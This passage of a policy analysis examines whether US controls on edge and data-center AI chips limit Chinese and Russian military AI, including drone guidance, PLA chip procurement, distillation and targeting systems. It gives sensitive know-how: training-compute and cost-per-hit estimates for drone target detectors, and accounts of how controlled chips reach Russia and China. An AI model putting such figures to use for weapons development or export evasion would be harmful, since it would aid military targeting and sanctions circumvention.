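BIS also has some control over edge chips at the factory. When a chip factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data center unless the company shows otherwise. Under the February 2025 text, the company could do so if an approved designer vouched for the chip's performance, or if a trusted packager attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that face a license requirement.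 A Chinese firm that designs an advanced chip for cars or robots and has it made in Taiwan is therefore already subject to this screening, even though the chip may never be used in a data center.

The most advanced edge chips come from a handful of factories, often the same ones that make data-center chips. This weakens the claim that edge chips are too dispersed to control, because they disperse only after people buy them.

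Controls on edge chips would face practical obstacles, though. The chips sell in enormous numbers, and huge stocks already exist in phones, cars and warehouses. Many companies make them, including Chinese ones such as Rockchip and Horizon Robotics, and older factories can produce the simpler designs. A module the size of a bank card is easy to post, and a smuggler needs only one to equip a drone, whereas someone training a frontier model would have to smuggle thousands of chips and find a building with enough electricity to run them.

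Western governments have tried to control cheap chips with many civilian uses. Since February 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted sales of these chips to Russia, along with a very wide range of other electronics. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the items most useful for its weapons, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion.

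Prices moved much more. Economists at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024. Prices for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries rose by 9%.

NVIDIA's edge modules also ended up in Russian weapons despite a ban on sales to Russia. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can find and choose targets on its own. Its computer was a Chinese-made board carrying a Jetson Orin module. This one find does not show how many modules Russia has, or how many drones it could not build because it lacked them.

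So controls on ordinary electronics raised prices but didn't come close to stopping supply. An 87% markup would raise the price of NVIDIA's Orin Nano developer kit from $249 to about $466, which would be a nuisance for the maker of a very cheap drone but trivial for the maker of a missile. The average markup may be a poor guide to the price of any one chip.

China differs from Russia as a target for controls. Russia could buy chips through China, but China has no supplier of comparable size to turn to if its own access is cut off. However, China has a large chip industry, which Russia lacks, and it assembles much of the world's electronics. A broad control would have to allow chips for millions of phones and cars while finding a way to stop the few that end up in weapons.

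The other main objection is the cost to American companies, which CSET raised about CPUs. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, and even narrow controls could lead Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors early, for fear of losing access later. Those sales would help pay for the development of better Chinese chips. The objection is probably stronger for edge chips, because Chinese alternatives are already on sale. A member of Congress sent BIS a constituent's similar warning that its 2022 rules would lead Chinese and other foreign products to replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies and wanted its controls to be as focused as possible.

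These objections are much weaker against a control on only the most powerful edge chips. Thor costs thousands of dollars, comes from a single designer and has to be made in an advanced factory. BIS could bring it under 3A090 by lowering the limit for chips outside data centers from 4,800 to 4,000. That would also cover gaming cards like the RTX 4090D, which NVIDIA cut down to stay under the current limit. It would not cover the AGX Orin or the even smaller modules that fit on a cheap drone.

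## Do controls on data-center chips limit military AI that runs on devices?

Miller and Lohn warned that an adversary without powerful data-center hardware might still compete on the battlefield, where weapons run AI on small chips. If they are right, controls on data-center chips could hold back China's chatbots but do little to limit its drones. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence so far, because Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Most are cheap drones, and many of those now carry some AI.

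### What AI adds to a cheap drone

Some of the most useful onboard AI in Ukraine is fairly simple. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the drone keeps flying toward it if the link breaks. The drone only has to keep that target in view from one frame to the next. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that American weapons have had such guidance for decades. The big changes are in scale and price. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone.

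Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. Suppose a drone costs $1,000, which is more than Ukraine pays for most expendable ones. If 15% arrive, the cost per drone that reaches its target is about $6,700. With the $300 module and a 75% success rate, that falls to about $1,730. Even if the module's price rose by 87%, the average markup on controlled goods that Russia buys from China, the figure would be only about $2,080.

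The CSIS figures are wide ranges from a battlefield, and a drone that reaches its target doesn't always destroy it. Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise and that every drone needs at least one human pilot. It is also unclear which chip the $300 module uses. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried NVIDIA's Jetson hardware, but the Orin Nano kit alone costs $249, so the module may well use a simpler processor.

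A drone that finds its own targets needs an object detector, and someone has to train it. CNAS put the need at tens to hundreds of controlled chips, but a single training run can take much less. YOLOv7-E6E, the large detector from Miller and Lohn's drone test, does 843 billion calculations per image, and training costs about three times as much per image as running the model. The standard benchmark has about 118,000 training images, and 300 passes through them would take:

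**3 × 843 billion × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ calculations**

One H100 could finish this training run in about four days. That assumes 250 trillion calculations per second, well below the chip's 16-bit rating with its AI circuits included. Training Grok 4 took more than five million times as many calculations. A real project would train many versions on more data, which may explain why the CNAS estimate is higher, but export controls can't do much to prevent a training run this small.

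Bresnick (2026) argues for tighter limits on chip sales in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, but concedes that computer vision in particular does "not necessarily require advanced chips".

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on chip controls. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers keep getting more out of the same hardware, and that small models become more valuable as people adopt them for specific jobs. A target detector is that kind of model, although Chatham House is referring to productivity and economic gains, not weapons. Its main example, DeepSeek, is less convincing. DeepSeek built competitive models cheaply, but Bresnick points out that it trained them on NVIDIA chips.

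Chatham House would add other controls, including limits on the queries people can run on a model and identity checks on cloud customers. Neither would affect a drone that carries its own copy of a model, because its user can run the model without going through a company.

### What China's armed forces ask for

Armed forces also use AI that runs only on servers, and they need trained models. In April 2026, two CSET analysts, McFaul and Bresnick, argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that American chips help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, with both. They had reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years.

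Many of the requests are for commercial language models, including DeepSeek's. One is for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". In late 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

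The PLA also asks for the chips themselves, and McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, shows actual purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University. The university does research related to military aircraft and missiles and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001.

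| Date | Buyer | Hardware | Stated use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, with V100 or A100 chips available | Not given | Request |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Request |
| July 2025 | PLA | Server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | Request |
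| January 2026 | University's cybersecurity school | Two rentals of servers with eight H200s each, for seven months | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Contracts |
| April 2026 | University institute | Time on at least 24 A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulation | Contract |
| October 2026 | University's management school | Two H200s | Not given | Purchase |

A request for chips does not prove that anyone delivered them, or that a weapon benefited if they did. The university's records are stronger evidence, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfill an order before announcing the winner. But the records contain little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers are, and a management school is an unlikely place for a weapons program.

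McFaul and Bresnick state that their documents cannot show how much the PLA uses American chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), an earlier study of more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, has similar limits. Many of the budgets were small, none of the requests was for a major weapons system, and the documents did not show whether the PLA adopted anything. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits citations to individual documents because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check them.

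CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyzed 2,857 award notices for PLA AI contracts from the same two years and identified 1,560 winning organizations. McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of the requests for computing power, but it was not among the newest reports on CSET's website in early October.

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, took the opposite view in a July 2025 CNN interview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*, he said that China's armed forces "simply can't rely on" American technology because Washington could limit it at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing capacity. Huang had a commercial interest. Semafor reported that China accounted for 13% of NVIDIA's sales in the fiscal year ending in January 2025.

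The procurement documents contradict Huang's claim that the PLA will not seek American technology. In November 2026 a congressional commission also concluded that China's military was seeking NVIDIA chips while Huawei's and Cambricon's still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). But many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, which fits Huang's point about reliability. His claim that the PLA does not need American chips is harder to refute, because a request for chips shows only that the buyer wants them.

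For example, the laboratory that requested sixteen H100s planned to use two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, together they take up about 204 GB, which fits on three H100s. Sixteen would let the laboratory fine-tune the models or run many copies. But NVIDIA's Thor, an edge module below the limit in the US chip rules, can also run models of both sizes, though much more slowly.

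### Where a chip shortage would matter

Controls most affect the training of large models. A leading general-purpose model takes far more chips to train than a target detector, and China doesn't make enough good ones. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will produce only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. To McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. Slowing those laboratories should therefore slow the PLA, even if the PLA never buys a controlled chip.

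The delay so far looks modest, since Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the closed ones. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China commission, also finds that Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite significant limits on computing. Part of the reason may be that restricted chips still reach China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces them through university purchases and Southeast Asian trade. Better enforcement might lengthen the delay, but Bresnick still describes controls as a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time.

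**Distillation** can transfer some of a large model's ability to a model small enough to run on a device, by training the small model on the large one's outputs. A small image classifier learns from the probabilities that the large model assigns to every category, which contain more information than a single correct label. A small language model can learn from the large model's written reasoning. DeepSeek made the 8-billion-parameter model that fits on a Jetson AGX Orin by training one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on reasoning from DeepSeek's own, much larger R1.

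Once the teacher exists, distillation needs few chips. CoAtNet-7, the image classifier that was too big for the European satellite, does 2,586 billion calculations per image. At the speed assumed above, one H100 could run it on a million images in about three hours. Training the student takes more computation, but a small model needs only a small cluster. A chip shortage would therefore matter only if a team had to build the teacher itself, and a Chinese team can download one for free or use an American company's model over the internet. Reuters reported in November that Chinese organizations were adopting increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own models on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne.

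Distillation is the most direct link between data-center chips and weapons that run AI on board, but there is little public evidence that militaries use it. McFaul and Bresnick mention distillation only as a way for Chinese laboratories to learn from American models. None of the requests they describe is for a distilled model to put on a drone.

The evidence is better for simulation and weapons design, which accounts for at least two entries in the table. Simulations can improve a drone's airframe or show how a missile might look to radar, and the finished weapon needs no powerful chip to benefit. But the amounts of computing are small. Ten million core-hours equals about 1,100 processor cores running for a year. The contract for time on 24 A100s cost 375,000 yuan (about $53,000), and the rented H200s cost about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour. Smugglers can supply dozens of chips even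 under fairly strict enforcement, so a national shortage probably wouldn't stop this work.

**Command systems** run on servers, and the clearest figures for them come from the United States. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps American officers find and select targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, finding targets was probably no longer the main limit on the campaign. Steckler adds that the United States struggled to achieve good strategic results with the bombing.

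The PLA wants similar systems. In one request in the study by Probasco and colleagues, it sought simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system could make drones with simple chips more useful, as long as their radio links survive jamming.

A chip shortage would limit these command systems less than it limits training, because they serve thousands of officers rather than millions of customers. One percent of Huawei's expected output would be 7,500 chips, and China's government could presumably give the armed forces priority. Chinese officials have already told AI laboratories to use domestic chips for inference, according to reports that Bresnick cites. The quality of the model matters more than the supply of chips for running it, and that quality depends on the laboratories that train the model.

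### Obstacles other than chips

The US military can buy any chip it wants but still has trouble fielding autonomous drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces and the defense industry, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups, including culture, bureaucracy, industry and testing.

Hardware is one of the technical problems. Steckler reports that the best object detectors for edge devices perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions, close to the gap that Miller and Lohn found in 2022 models. But data is at least as serious a problem. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and nobody has anything comparable for a battlefield. Smoke, dust and decoys also make objects harder to detect, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and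 pretending to be trees.

Other failures had little to do with computing. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on the program blamed bureaucracy. The Army also spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but some units left the Shadows behind when they deployed. Mass-producing drones would also be difficult because American manufacturers lack replacements for many Chinese parts.

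China has those parts, but its armed forces describe some of the same technical and human problems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers for RAND. The gaps that PLA writers discuss include scarce data, weak algorithms and officers who know too little about AI, but not a shortage of chips. This is only weak evidence that the PLA has enough chips, because journal articles may not reflect what units experience and writers may avoid disclosing a dependence on foreign hardware.

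More computing could ease the shortage of data. Some PLA researchers propose adding simulated data to scarce real data, and large models can help label the data they collect. Steckler also argues that some tasks, such as telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one, need more sophisticated models than today's detectors. Developers are trying models that combine images with language-based reasoning, but these still work mostly in simulations and demonstrations, and they are far too slow to make decisions on a drone. If they become fast enough for drones, onboard AI will depend much more on large training runs, and controls on data-center chips will affect drones more.
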